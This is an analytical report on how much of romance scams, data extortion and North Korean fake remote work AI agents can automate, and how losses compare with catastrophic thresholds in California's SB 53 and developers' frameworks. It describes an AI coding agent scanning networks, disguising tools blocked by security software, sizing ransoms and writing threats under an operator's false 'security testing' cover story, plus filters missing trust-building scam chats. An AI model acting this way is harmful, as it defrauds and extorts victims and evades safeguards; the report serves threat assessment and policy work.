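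The human partners weren't scammers either. They chatted as part of their normal work duties, and the researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far more desperate motives. But scam compounds also take on workers with no experience and train them from scripts, so the comparison still shows that the agent did better than beginners.

The setting made it easier for both partners to gain participants' trust. Participants had agreed to talk every day, and each partner introduced itself as part of the study team. A real scammer has to get strangers to answer, and many never do. Installing a free app at the request of someone from a university study also takes much less trust than sending your savings to a stranger. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about finding targets and very little about taking payment.

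The study does show that an agent could keep up a false identity for a week. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. The agent once forgot a participant's name, and the participant accepted its excuse that it was forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but participants may also have noticed something odd without considering AI as an explanation. Both models are now well behind the best available, so an agent built on a current model would probably be more convincing.

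A separate test suggests that developers would struggle to spot this phase from the messages alone. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The filters flagged some of them, but always by mistake, such as by treating a friendly joke as harassment. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of tax scams in the same test because those contain open threats and demands, while a trust-building conversation looks like friendship until somebody mentions money. The test covered only filters that judge one message at a time, and a developer can also look at how an account behaves over weeks.

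### Voice calls and groups of agents

In 2024, Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, a voice-scam system that connected a language model to synthetic speech and a telephone line. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive artificial voices in scam calls, reports that their experiments showed such agents can extract sensitive information at substantial rates. These calls are much shorter than a romance-baiting scam, so the agent needs less memory and consistency.

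In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) built an agent that remembers earlier parts of a conversation and adapts to the other side's replies, then turned its scripts into lifelike speech. The agent talked to simulated users. Badhe calls the result a "fully automated scam pipeline", but it covers only the call. The experiment didn't require a phone account that would survive complaints or a bank account to receive the money.

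Groups of agents could win a victim's trust in a way that a single agent can't, because a victim may trust an investment more if other investors seem to be doing well. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) examines the risk of financial fraud by collaborating agents on social platforms. Date Bait already imitated a crowd of successful investors crudely, with a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their bonuses and prizes. These clients didn't need to plan or talk to each other, so scammers can get some of the benefit of a crowd without autonomous agents.

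### Finding targets and keeping accounts

Scammers can now mass-produce material to attract targets. In 2026 Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that posted AI-generated images and celebrity bait in Facebook Groups, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The scammers told people who responded that they had won a prize and had to pay to claim it. Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. Meta also reports that deepfake videos of public figures have become a main tool for promoting fake investments, and these videos can bring in victims without weeks of romance.

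Keeping the accounts open is harder than filling them with content. Meta found another 575,000 accounts, mostly created in Pakistan and left dormant, which it thinks someone was storing for later use in scams. A program had apparently generated the names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of repeated Hindi consonants. Better language models would easily produce believable names, but they wouldn't necessarily hide other signals at registration, or the fact that a huge number of accounts were run from a few devices, which helped expose the Nigerian network.

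Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in 2025 for links to criminal scam centres. Meta claims that most scam-syndicate accounts disappear before they contact anyone. These figures don't show how many accounts survive, and Meta has an interest in presenting its defences as effective. Meta itself says that scam centres in Cambodia remained prolific.

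Closed accounts are partly an expense for a scam centre. Gressel and colleagues found that workers often set up profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100 each. If an agent can hold a conversation for a few dollars, the account could cost more than the labour. Cheaper labour would still help a scammer, but each profile that a platform closes would reduce the savings.

Scammers don't seem to have trouble setting up a fake investment platform. A trafficking victim in the same interviews had heard that a copy of an investment website, including its source code, cost a little over $200. AI can now quickly produce a fake business's website, emails and paperwork, but this lowers a cost that was already low. Running the platform takes more judgment, because someone has to decide what gains to show and when to let a victim withdraw money.

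### Why payment and money movement still need people

In all 145 insider accounts, senior specialists took over for the Sinker phase. Gressel and colleagues explain that this phase is short and that a mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist must read the victim's mood and respond to resistance while co-workers manage the false transactions and the laundering. Insiders consistently considered these jobs too important to automate.

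Meta reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. It had seen scammers use AI at every stage over the previous six months, but its investigations confirmed that AI "has not automated the fraud attack chain end-to-end". Besides online infrastructure, it identified three bottlenecks, all of which involve the financial system:

- Scammers need convincing financial entities that can accept money. Banks in many countries must collect identifying information before opening an account, which most online services don't have to do.
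- They have to move money in ways that keep the victim's trust. Early withdrawals often have to be real, so the scammer is paying out as well as taking in.
- They have to launder the proceeds through complex networks, where other companies and the police may interfere. During a joint operation in May 2026, for instance, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million linked to scam networks.

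Meta doesn't publish the evidence behind this list, and it isn't in the best position to observe these stages. Its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) acknowledges that online platforms typically see very little of a scam once the victim starts paying, though Meta gets some information from banks and other partners. Its conclusion is more credible because the insiders, who saw the crime from the scammers' side, also said that humans handled the payments and laundering.

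The two accounts give different reasons, though. Meta describes work that is hard to automate, while the insiders describe work that bosses won't delegate to AI. The difference matters for setting a threshold. If the work is too hard for current models, developers could watch for a change by testing whether new models can do it. If bosses are being cautious, a model might already be good enough, and the change would come when one syndicate tried it and its competitors noticed the profits. None of the experiments above had an agent take a real payment or launder money, so there is little evidence to decide between these explanations.

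Gressel and colleagues predict that falling costs will ultimately enable end-to-end automation, but also that humans will probably still handle the final extraction of money. These predictions seem to conflict. The second seems more likely to hold for large romance-baiting scams, where one botched conversation could cost the syndicate tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, than for small scams. The fake charities that Meta removed in 2026, for example, sent donors to consumer payment services, and many donors never realised it was a scam. A scam like that doesn't end in a long negotiation and needs much less financial infrastructure.

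### Whether any campaign has run without people

Meta, OpenAI, and Gressel and colleagues document no romance or investment scam that ran from start to finish without people. Date Bait comes closest, but it had teams of staff. Meta also says it hasn't yet seen criminals use agents extensively at scale.

This is decent evidence about the big scam centres up to the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about other scammers. Someone running a small scam alone with a downloaded model would have no workers for researchers to interview and no ChatGPT account for OpenAI to ban. The only trace might be fake profiles, which Meta could remove without learning that an agent ran them. Anthropic, Google, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, Europol and Interpol may also hold information about cases that these three sources missed.

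The evidence therefore most strongly supports money movement and the final extraction as bottlenecks, followed by keeping accounts open. Building trust takes most of the labour, but the price of models seems to limit its automation more than their ability does. An agent that took over this stage could replace thousands of scam workers before it greatly increased the number of victims, because the syndicate would still have to collect and launder the extra victims' payments.

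## How much of data extortion and fake remote work can AI agents run?

AI agents can do most of the hacking in a data extortion campaign, and in one 2025 case a model also worked out how much to demand and wrote the threats. People still directed the campaigns described below, and none of the accounts shows an agent negotiating with a victim or collecting a payment. In fraudulent remote work, models seem to do most of the job for some of the workers, but the schemes in US court cases also relied on someone at a US address to receive the employer's laptop.

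### The GTG-2002 campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The operation, which Anthropic labels GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more, according to Anthropic. The criminal relied on the threat of publication and didn't encrypt the victims' systems.

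Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones. Inside a victim's network, it identified the most important machines and collected login details. When security software blocked the operator's tools, Claude produced disguised versions. Anthropic's account is a little inconsistent about who was in charge at this stage. Anthropic says Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network, but also says it gave "real-time assistance" and guidance, so it's hard to tell how often the operator stepped in during a break-in.

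Claude then extracted thousands of records from the stolen files, including social security numbers, bank details and medical information, and sorted them by how they could be used to make money. The victims at this stage included a defence contractor, so some of the material was subject to US arms-export controls.

Claude analysed the victim's financial records to set the ransom demand. It wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, and extorting the individuals named in it. The ransom notes cited the victim's finances and number of employees, threatened trouble with industry regulators, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours with penalties that grew over time. The notes appeared on the victim's machines at startup.

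The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, priorities for choosing targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic's simulated examples also show an operator supplying access details, dropping some targets and asking for particular systems. The operator presumably also read the victims' replies and controlled the Bitcoin wallet.

Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had received and paid a demand within the usual range, the total would have been about $1.3 million to $8.5 million. The real total was probably much lower, since some victims of extortion refuse to pay.

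### Extortion cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data extortion. AI agents did nearly all of the work in one suspected affiliate's attacks. The affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate systems, in about 34 hours.

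In a more serious case, the operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to pressure the company into paying. These criminals often didn't understand the victim's systems, and gave an agent a general goal and let it work until it finished. The intrusion comes close to what developers mean by end-to-end autonomy.

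Anthropic found that humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the agents' work. It also warns that autonomy is not a measure of harm, because several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. This supports the objection that a trigger based on autonomy can miss a model that is dangerous because it makes skilled people faster. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

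A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. That is at least three times the most GTG-2002 usually sought. GTG-50020 ran agents that found and exploited weaknesses in web applications without supervision. The criminal also used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got through the identity checks with automated steps, and stored the verified accounts for later.

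Anthropic doesn't connect those accounts to the extortion attempt, but they matter because Meta named accounts that can accept money as one of the bottlenecks for scammers. An exchange may be easier to fool than a bank, but the case suggests that this bottleneck is already easing in some places.

The price of AI may also matter less to extortionists than to the scam compounds. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from companies they broke into and used them to run their own attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name.

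### JadePuffer and the claim of an extortion without people

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. Ransomware attackers usually encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to restore it. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". The agent got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing application, collected passwords and keys, and moved to a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note.

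The evidence that a model ran the technical part is fairly strong. The attack used more than 600 distinct pieces of code, and the code contained explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. When a login failed, a correction for the specific cause followed 31 seconds later. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, work out the cause and write the new code. This rules out someone typing the commands, but someone who only watched and pressed "approve" might leave much the same trace.

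In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a human chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal. According to CyberScoop, this indicates that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, although Clark does not establish its origin in his report. If CyberScoop is right, a human supplied the access to the main target and the agent did the rest.

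The extortion was badly executed. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developer documentation, but it's also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or the operator controls the wallet. If the model reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. According to the agent's code, the victim's data had been backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

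Other security companies were less impressed. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, a colleague at the security company Expel, thought a person was still directing the model and looked distinctly unskilled. The security company ZeroFox considers such agents unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. It expects the next case to come from an unknown or low-reputation group rather than a leading gang. That seems plausible, since an established gang needs victims to believe that paying will get their data back.

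As of July, Sysdig had seen no attacks on other victims. It has since published a second report on the same attacker, describing ransomware built to destroy AI models, so JadePuffer seems to have been more than a single experiment.

The table compares who did what in three of these cases. "Unclear" means that the published account doesn't settle the point.

| Stage | GTG-2002 | ShinyHunters affiliates | JadePuffer |
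|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | The operator set priorities and Claude scanned for weak systems | Mostly people | A person |
| Breaking in and taking data | Claude, with an unclear amount of direction | Agents did nearly all of it in one case | The agent, with a password of unknown origin; the data theft is unverified |
| Sorting the data | Claude | Agents, with people reviewing the results | The agent picked out valuable databases |
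| Setting the demand | Claude | Probably people | Unclear |
| Writing the threat | Claude | Unclear | The agent |
| Negotiating | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of any |
| Collecting the money | Unclear, presumably the operator | Unclear, presumably people | Doubtful, because of the wallet |

GTG-2002 delegated the most extortion work to AI, and JadePuffer had the best-documented autonomous attack. No case shows both extensive delegation and well-documented autonomy. The bottom rows, on negotiation and payment, are nearly empty, partly because Anthropic sees what criminals ask Claude to do and Sysdig sees what happens on a server, while negotiation goes through private email and payment through cryptocurrency. An agent could already be negotiating with victims without either company noticing.

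### What a test of intrusion leaves out

JadePuffer's main target was an exposed server with a default security key that had been public since 2020, so its success there is little evidence that a model could break into the well-defended systems described in OpenAI's cyber thresholds. But extortionists can make a living from neglected systems. If agents became very good at finding and blackmailing small organisations with poor security, the crime could grow a great deal before any model met a cyber threshold as written.

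The model may not need to steal the data itself. A criminal can buy stolen records, or get them from a disgruntled employee, and ask a model only to decide what the records are worth and whom to threaten. In 2025, Anthropic found a user of a Russian-language crime forum using Claude to build profiles of victims from data that malware had already taken from their computers. Anthropic doesn't describe any extortion in that case.

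Setting the ransom is ordinary financial analysis. The extortionist wants the largest sum the victim will pay. A gang working from outside has to guess at the victim's cash reserves, while a model that has read the accounts can estimate them. A company would want the same skill from a model that reviews a takeover target, so a developer can't treat it as suspicious in itself. A test that ends when the data leaves the network won't measure this skill.

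Cheap AI labour could also change who gets threatened. One of Anthropic's simulated profit plans, for an organisation with a donor list, includes threatening the larger donors individually. Suppose, hypothetically, that a charity has 5,000 donors and one in a hundred would pay $500 to keep a donation private. The list would be worth $25,000. At an hour per donor, a human blackmailer would need about two and a half years of full-time work, and would do better to send one demand to the charity. An agent that costs 20 cents per donor could work through the list for $1,000. A single intrusion would then lead to 5,000 extortion attempts, but a cyber test would count only the intrusion.

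Threatening to publish data is also technically easier than ransomware. JadePuffer's agent mishandled the encryption key, which made its offer to the victim worthless. An extortionist who has only copied data doesn't have to restore anything, and only needs the victim to believe that the copy will be deleted. A model too unreliable to run ransomware might therefore run data extortion well.

The mismatch runs the other way too. GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic documented in November 2025, involved largely autonomous intrusion and no extortion.

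### How the North Korean schemes work

The best-documented fraudulent remote-worker schemes are North Korean. Workers pose as residents of the United States or another country, take remote IT jobs and send the wages to the regime. They use AI for several stages of the scheme and rely on people in the United States for others.

The worker needs an **identity** that will pass an employer's checks. In one scheme, workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Some people specialise in supplying identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received 60 months in prison over a scheme to steal US identities and sell them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the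 Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. Anthropic found North Korean workers using Claude to invent professional histories and portfolios, and to look up cultural references that would make them seem authentic.

**Application and interview.** The workers used Claude to tailor their résumés to each job advertisement, write cover letters and rehearse answers. They also used it during live coding tests. A person seems to have attended the interviews, since Anthropic doesn't describe a model doing so in the worker's place.

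Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the fake remote workers' use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. By type of task, 61% was building the visible parts of websites and applications, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers. Claude also wrote the workers' messages to colleagues. These percentages are shares of the workers' use of Claude, so they don't measure how much of the whole scheme Claude carried out.

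**The laptop.** Employers often send new staff a computer, and in these schemes it goes to an accomplice who runs a "laptop farm". The accomplice keeps it running at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad while appearing to be in the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman did this for North Korean workers and filled out identity forms for them. She charged $176,850 in total. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced sentences of 108 and 92 months for two other facilitators, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026).

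The wages have to leave the country without revealing who earned them. A judge ordered Chapman to forfeit about $284,000 meant for the North Koreans, which suggests that at least some hosts handle money as well as laptops.

Anthropic cites an FBI assessment that the schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the sums in court cases are much smaller. The Wangs' scheme produced just over $5 million across several years, or about $50,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short. To reach even $200 million a year, North Korea would need 40 schemes that each earned in one year what the Wangs' did in several. Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the business, or the FBI's estimate may be too high. Anthropic doesn't explain how the FBI arrived at that estimate.

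### When the agent does the job

North Korea used to train its fake remote workers for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, so its training capacity limited how many it could place. Anthropic concludes that AI has effectively removed this limit. It describes workers who couldn't write basic code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, but who kept engineering jobs and satisfied their employers.

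This conclusion may be a bit too strong. Anthropic infers the workers' lack of skill from their requests, but capable programmers also ask models to write routine code. Some of its simulated examples are stronger evidence. In one, the user asks how to use Outlook, and in another, the user asks what a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic means. Someone who needs that kind of help adds little to the code, and mostly appears in interviews and relays messages between the employer and the model.

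The next step would be for an agent to do the job without a person relaying messages. Anthropic thinks each operator can probably hold several jobs already, but it doesn't say how many operators do. Consider a hypothetical group of 20 operators with one full-time job each. If agents did seven hours of every eight-hour workday, each operator could cover eight jobs, provided their meetings didn't overlap. The group would then hold 160 jobs.

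It would also need 160 identities, 160 payroll arrangements and, in most cases, 160 laptops, which a person has to receive and plug in. One host can look after many machines, but repeatedly receiving computers for different people at one house is risky, and the FBI can arrest the host. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who each received 18 months, were the seventh and eighth laptop hosts sentenced in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. If agents take over the work, hosts and identities probably become the bottleneck.

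Freelance work could avoid part of this. In one of Anthropic's simulated exchanges, a client looking for developers asks for an hourly fee, and such a client may never send a computer. Companies that let staff work on their own machines would have the same weakness. An agent that found freelance jobs, did them and billed for them would need a name, a payment account and perhaps a face for the occasional call. None of the cases above shows an agent doing this.

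### Why fake remote work fits a fraud threshold badly

Fake remote work depends most on competence at the job. The workers used Claude mostly for ordinary programming, and every developer of coding models is trying to make them better at it. A developer could test whether a model can invent a career or pass a coding interview under a false name, but those tests would miss most of what the workers used Claude for. A threshold based on whether a model can hold down a remote engineering job would apply to any sufficiently useful model, even one that no criminal had used.

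The loss is also hard to count. Knoot and Prince's operations generated $1.2 million in wages and cost employers more than $1.5 million to clean up, according to Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*. The employers lost about $1.5 million if the work was worth the wages, or about $2.7 million if it was worthless. As models improve, the work should get better and the employer's loss per job should shrink, even while the operators earn more. If a threshold is based on victims' losses, the problem could therefore appear to shrink as the scheme grows.

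Much of the harm falls on people other than the employer. When the Justice Department announced a set of guilty pleas, an FBI official described a campaign to evade US sanctions and fund the regime's weapons programmes. That harm depends on who receives the wages, which a test of the model can't measure. An American who secretly used an agent to hold three jobs would deceive his employers in a similar way, but his wages wouldn't fund weapons.

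A fake employee may also steal data later. The employer has given this worker a valid login, perhaps with access to source code or customer records, so copying files doesn't require a break-in, and a test of an agent's ability to break in would miss this kind of theft. An operator whose agents held 160 jobs would have accounts inside up to 160 companies. He has a reason not to steal from an employer while the job lasts, because he could lose the salary. Once an employer became suspicious, he might take the files and use them for extortion.

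## Can losses spread over many victims reach a catastrophic severity bar?

Total fraud losses far exceed California's $1 billion bar each year, and one large criminal enterprise can plausibly exceed it too. But California requires the loss to come from a "single incident", and a scam with thousands of separate victims probably isn't one. OpenAI's bar is at least 200 times higher, and only the highest estimate of all consumer fraud in the United States comes close to it.

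### The amounts that developers and states have set

A severity bar is the minimum harm, in deaths or money, for a risk to count as catastrophic under a framework or law.

| Instrument | Amount of money | Where the loss must come from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | A single incident |
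| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | "Hundreds of billions of dollars" of economic damage | Not specified |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | "Significant financial loss" | Fraud, extortion and scams at scale |

California's law covers "tangible or intangible property", according to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so money in a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet should count.

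OpenAI set its lower bar in the framework it wrote to meet its legal duties, and it notes there that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The lower bar has some force because OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The same document mentions autonomous theft and extortion in its definition of loss of control, but its risk tiers for loss of control describe how well a model works alone, deceives people and evades monitoring, and include no measure of money stolen.

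The higher bar is in the framework under which OpenAI has promised to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The figure could change in the rewrite that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. "Hundreds of billions" presumably means at least $200 billion, the figure used below.

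Meta gives no dollar amount, but it requires every catastrophic outcome to have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects. That rules out losses that are large only for one household, but it doesn't establish whether $100 million or $10 billion would be enough.

### What the loss statistics count

Published estimates of fraud losses differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because they count different things.

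| Publisher | Year of losses | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2024 | $16.6 billion | Losses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, of which about $13.7 billion came from fraud |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reported | 2024 | $12.5 billion | Losses in consumers' fraud reports |
| FTC, adjusted | 2023 | $23.7 billion to $158.3 billion | Estimated losses of US consumers, including losses that nobody reported |
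| FTC, adjusted | 2024 | Up to about $196 billion | Same as above |
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime | 2023 | $18 billion to $37 billion | Estimated scam losses in East and Southeast Asia |
| Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency | 2024 | At least $9.9 billion | Cryptocurrency sent to addresses that the company links to scams |

The FBI and FTC rely on victims to report their losses accurately. Many victims never report, out of embarrassment or because they expect nothing to come of it, so the reported totals are almost certainly too low. The same loss can also appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together could count it more than once.

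The FTC adjusts its figures to account for unreported losses. At the top of the 2024 range, it assumes that consumers lost nearly 16 times what they reported. The range is wide mainly because it depends on assumptions about how often people report large losses, and a few large losses make up much of the total. The top figure is possible, but it shouldn't be treated as the best estimate.

The UN range covers victims in only one region, so it leaves out Americans and Europeans who lose money to scam compounds in Cambodia or Myanmar. The US Treasury estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scam operations based in Southeast Asia in 2024. Chainalysis's total omits payments in ordinary money and payments to scam addresses it hasn't identified. The company also sells tracing services, so it has some interest in the problem looking large, though its total is one of the lower ones here.

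None of these figures separates scams that used AI from scams that didn't, so they give only an upper limit on how much of this crime AI could have caused so far.

### How many victims it takes

If the average victim loses $10,000, scammers need 100,000 victims to cause $1 billion in losses. If one contact in a thousand ends in a loss, they have to contact 100 million people. To cause $200 billion in losses, they need 20 million victims and 20 billion contacts, which is more than two for every person on Earth.

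The assumed average is reasonable for consumer fraud in general. Americans sent the FTC about 2.6 million fraud reports for 2024. In the 38% that included a loss, the mean loss was between $12,000 and $13,000. The mean is the right figure for calculating total losses, but the median was only about $500, so a typical victim loses far less than $10,000 and a minority lose a great deal.

Investment scams are much more lucrative. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud for 2024, with losses of $6.57 billion, or roughly $137,000 per complaint. People who lost their savings are probably more likely to complain to the FBI than people who lost $200, so the true average is likely lower.

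| Average loss | Victims for $1 billion | Contacts for $1 billion | Victims for $200 billion | Contacts for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2 million | 2 billion | 400 million | 400 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 20 million | 20 billion |
| $137,000 | 7,300 | 7.3 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 billion |

The table uses the same success rate for every row, which makes the bottom row look easier to achieve than it is. A scam that takes $137,000 from someone usually needs weeks of conversation and several payments, and some targets will drop out at every step. If only one contact in 10,000 succeeded, reaching $1 billion in the bottom row would take 73 million contacts, which is still fewer than in the middle row.

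So an operation with good automation could cause $1 billion in losses. In 2026, Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 fake accounts and Pages. If each one lasted long enough to contact 200 people, a network of that size could make 100 million approaches. But to reach $200 billion, even at the average loss from investment fraud, scammers would need 1.5 million victims, about 30 times the number who reported investment fraud to the FBI in 2024.

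The operations investigators have described are far below $1 billion. OpenAI thought that Date Bait, the fake dating agency in Cambodia, probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. If 500 people a month lost $10,000 each, which is a guess, the network would have taken $60 million a year and needed almost 17 years to reach $1 billion.

Extorting companies takes fewer victims, but it is still far from reaching the bar, even with large demands. The criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations in a month usually asked for no more than $500,000. It would take 2,000 payments of that size to make $1 billion, or nearly ten years at 17 victims a month if every victim paid $500,000.

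### Whether one enterprise can pass $1 billion

In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, over compounds where, they allege, forced labourers ran cryptocurrency investment scams. The Justice Department also asked a court to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. Prince Group has denied wrongdoing.

Losses of $15 billion to this one group would be 15 times California's figure. But the $15 billion is the value of assets, and the victims' losses could have been higher or lower.

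The rise in bitcoin's price accounts for much of the gap. At the end of 2020 a bitcoin cost a little under $30,000, so the same coins would have been worth less than $4 billion. For anyone who obtained them at that price or earlier, most of the $15 billion came from the later rise in price. Prosecutors also allege that the group laundered money through other businesses, including gambling and bitcoin mining, so the coins may not all come from scam victims. But a criminal enterprise spends much of what it takes on buildings, bribes, staff and luxuries, so its victims could have lost more than the coins originally cost.

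Prosecutors tie far smaller losses to identifiable victims. They describe a Brooklyn network that moved more than $18 million from over 250 people, or about $72,000 each. At that average, reaching $1 billion would take around 14,000 victims. Prosecutors also cite a claim that the group was making more than $30 million a day from scams and related activities in 2018. At that rate, the group would have made $1 billion in about five weeks. But the claim may be exaggerated, and it covers more than scams.

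It seems likely, then, that an enterprise on the alleged scale could cost its victims more than $1 billion over several years. The Treasury's estimate supports this, because a group responsible for a tenth of Americans' losses to Southeast Asian scams in 2024 would have taken $1 billion from Americans that year alone. But the case is not an example of a billion-dollar fraud run by AI agents, because the alleged scheme depended on large numbers of people, many of them held against their will.

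### Victim, campaign, operator or model

Whether fraud reaches a severity bar depends heavily on which losses are added together. In a hypothetical case, 50 criminal operators use the same AI model. Each runs four campaigns a year, where a campaign is one coordinated operation from choosing targets to collecting the money. Each campaign defrauds 2,000 people of an average of $10,000 each.

| What is counted | Total loss |
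|---|---|
| One victim | $10,000 |
| One campaign | $20 million |
| One operator for a year | $80 million |
| One model for a year | $4 billion |
| One model for three years | $12 billion |

Whether the same crimes reach a $1 billion bar depends on how we count losses. A single campaign causes $20 million in losses, but all the campaigns run with one model in a year add up to $4 billion. Neither amount reaches $200 billion, which would take 2,500 such operators using the model in a single year.

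For a decision about releasing a model, it makes the most sense to total losses per model. The developer releases the model once, and all 50 operators may then use it. Counting losses by campaign would let the developer treat each operator as a small problem.

One problem with counting by model is that a popular model will accumulate more harm than an obscure one simply because more criminals use it, just as more scams pass through a popular brand of phone. Another is that operators mix tools. If an operator drafts messages with one company's model, translates them with a second and makes video with a third, it's not obvious which model to count the $80 million against.

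OpenAI doesn't say whether its "hundreds of billions" must come from a single incident, so it could count the combined losses from every crime committed with a model. Meta's wording about scaled scams can also be read as covering total losses. The state laws are stricter about which losses can be added together.

### How California settled on "a single incident"

An earlier draft of SB 53 was much better suited to this kind of fraud. The July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described losses arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* gives the same wording. A year of romance-baiting scams by one syndicate would easily count as a "scheme" or "course of conduct", but those words were no longer in the bill by September.

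| Part of the definition | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Theft and extortion | With limited human intervention | With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |

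The amendments made the casualty bar easier to reach but tightened the conditions for theft and extortion. The July wording might even have covered criminals who approve each large transfer.

Legislators made these changes after the July hearing. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explains that the bill had come back because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. A floor analysis from the California Legislature lists the same item. Neither document explains why "scheme, or course of conduct" was removed. Opponents may have objected to the phrase, or the drafters may have been shortening a long sentence.

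SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide what it covers. Decent arguments support a narrow reading. Courts often infer that legislators meant to exclude something when they removed the words that covered it. California's drafters had also written a broader rule before. One version of SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". And SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents to include the date of the incident, which fits a break-in better than 18 months of scam messages.

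A clause near the end of the act partly supports a broader reading, because it requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The definition also refers to a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can continue over time. If a criminal gives one agent one instruction and it defrauds 100,000 people, a lawyer could argue that all the losses arise from a single incident of the model acting without supervision.

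Three hypothetical cases show where the line might fall:

- An agent gets into a payment company and empties 100,000 customers' accounts overnight. This is almost certainly one incident, even though the losses fall on many people.
- An agent steals data from a software provider, then sends separate ransom demands to the provider's 200 customers. There was one break-in but 200 acts of extortion, so a court could go either way.
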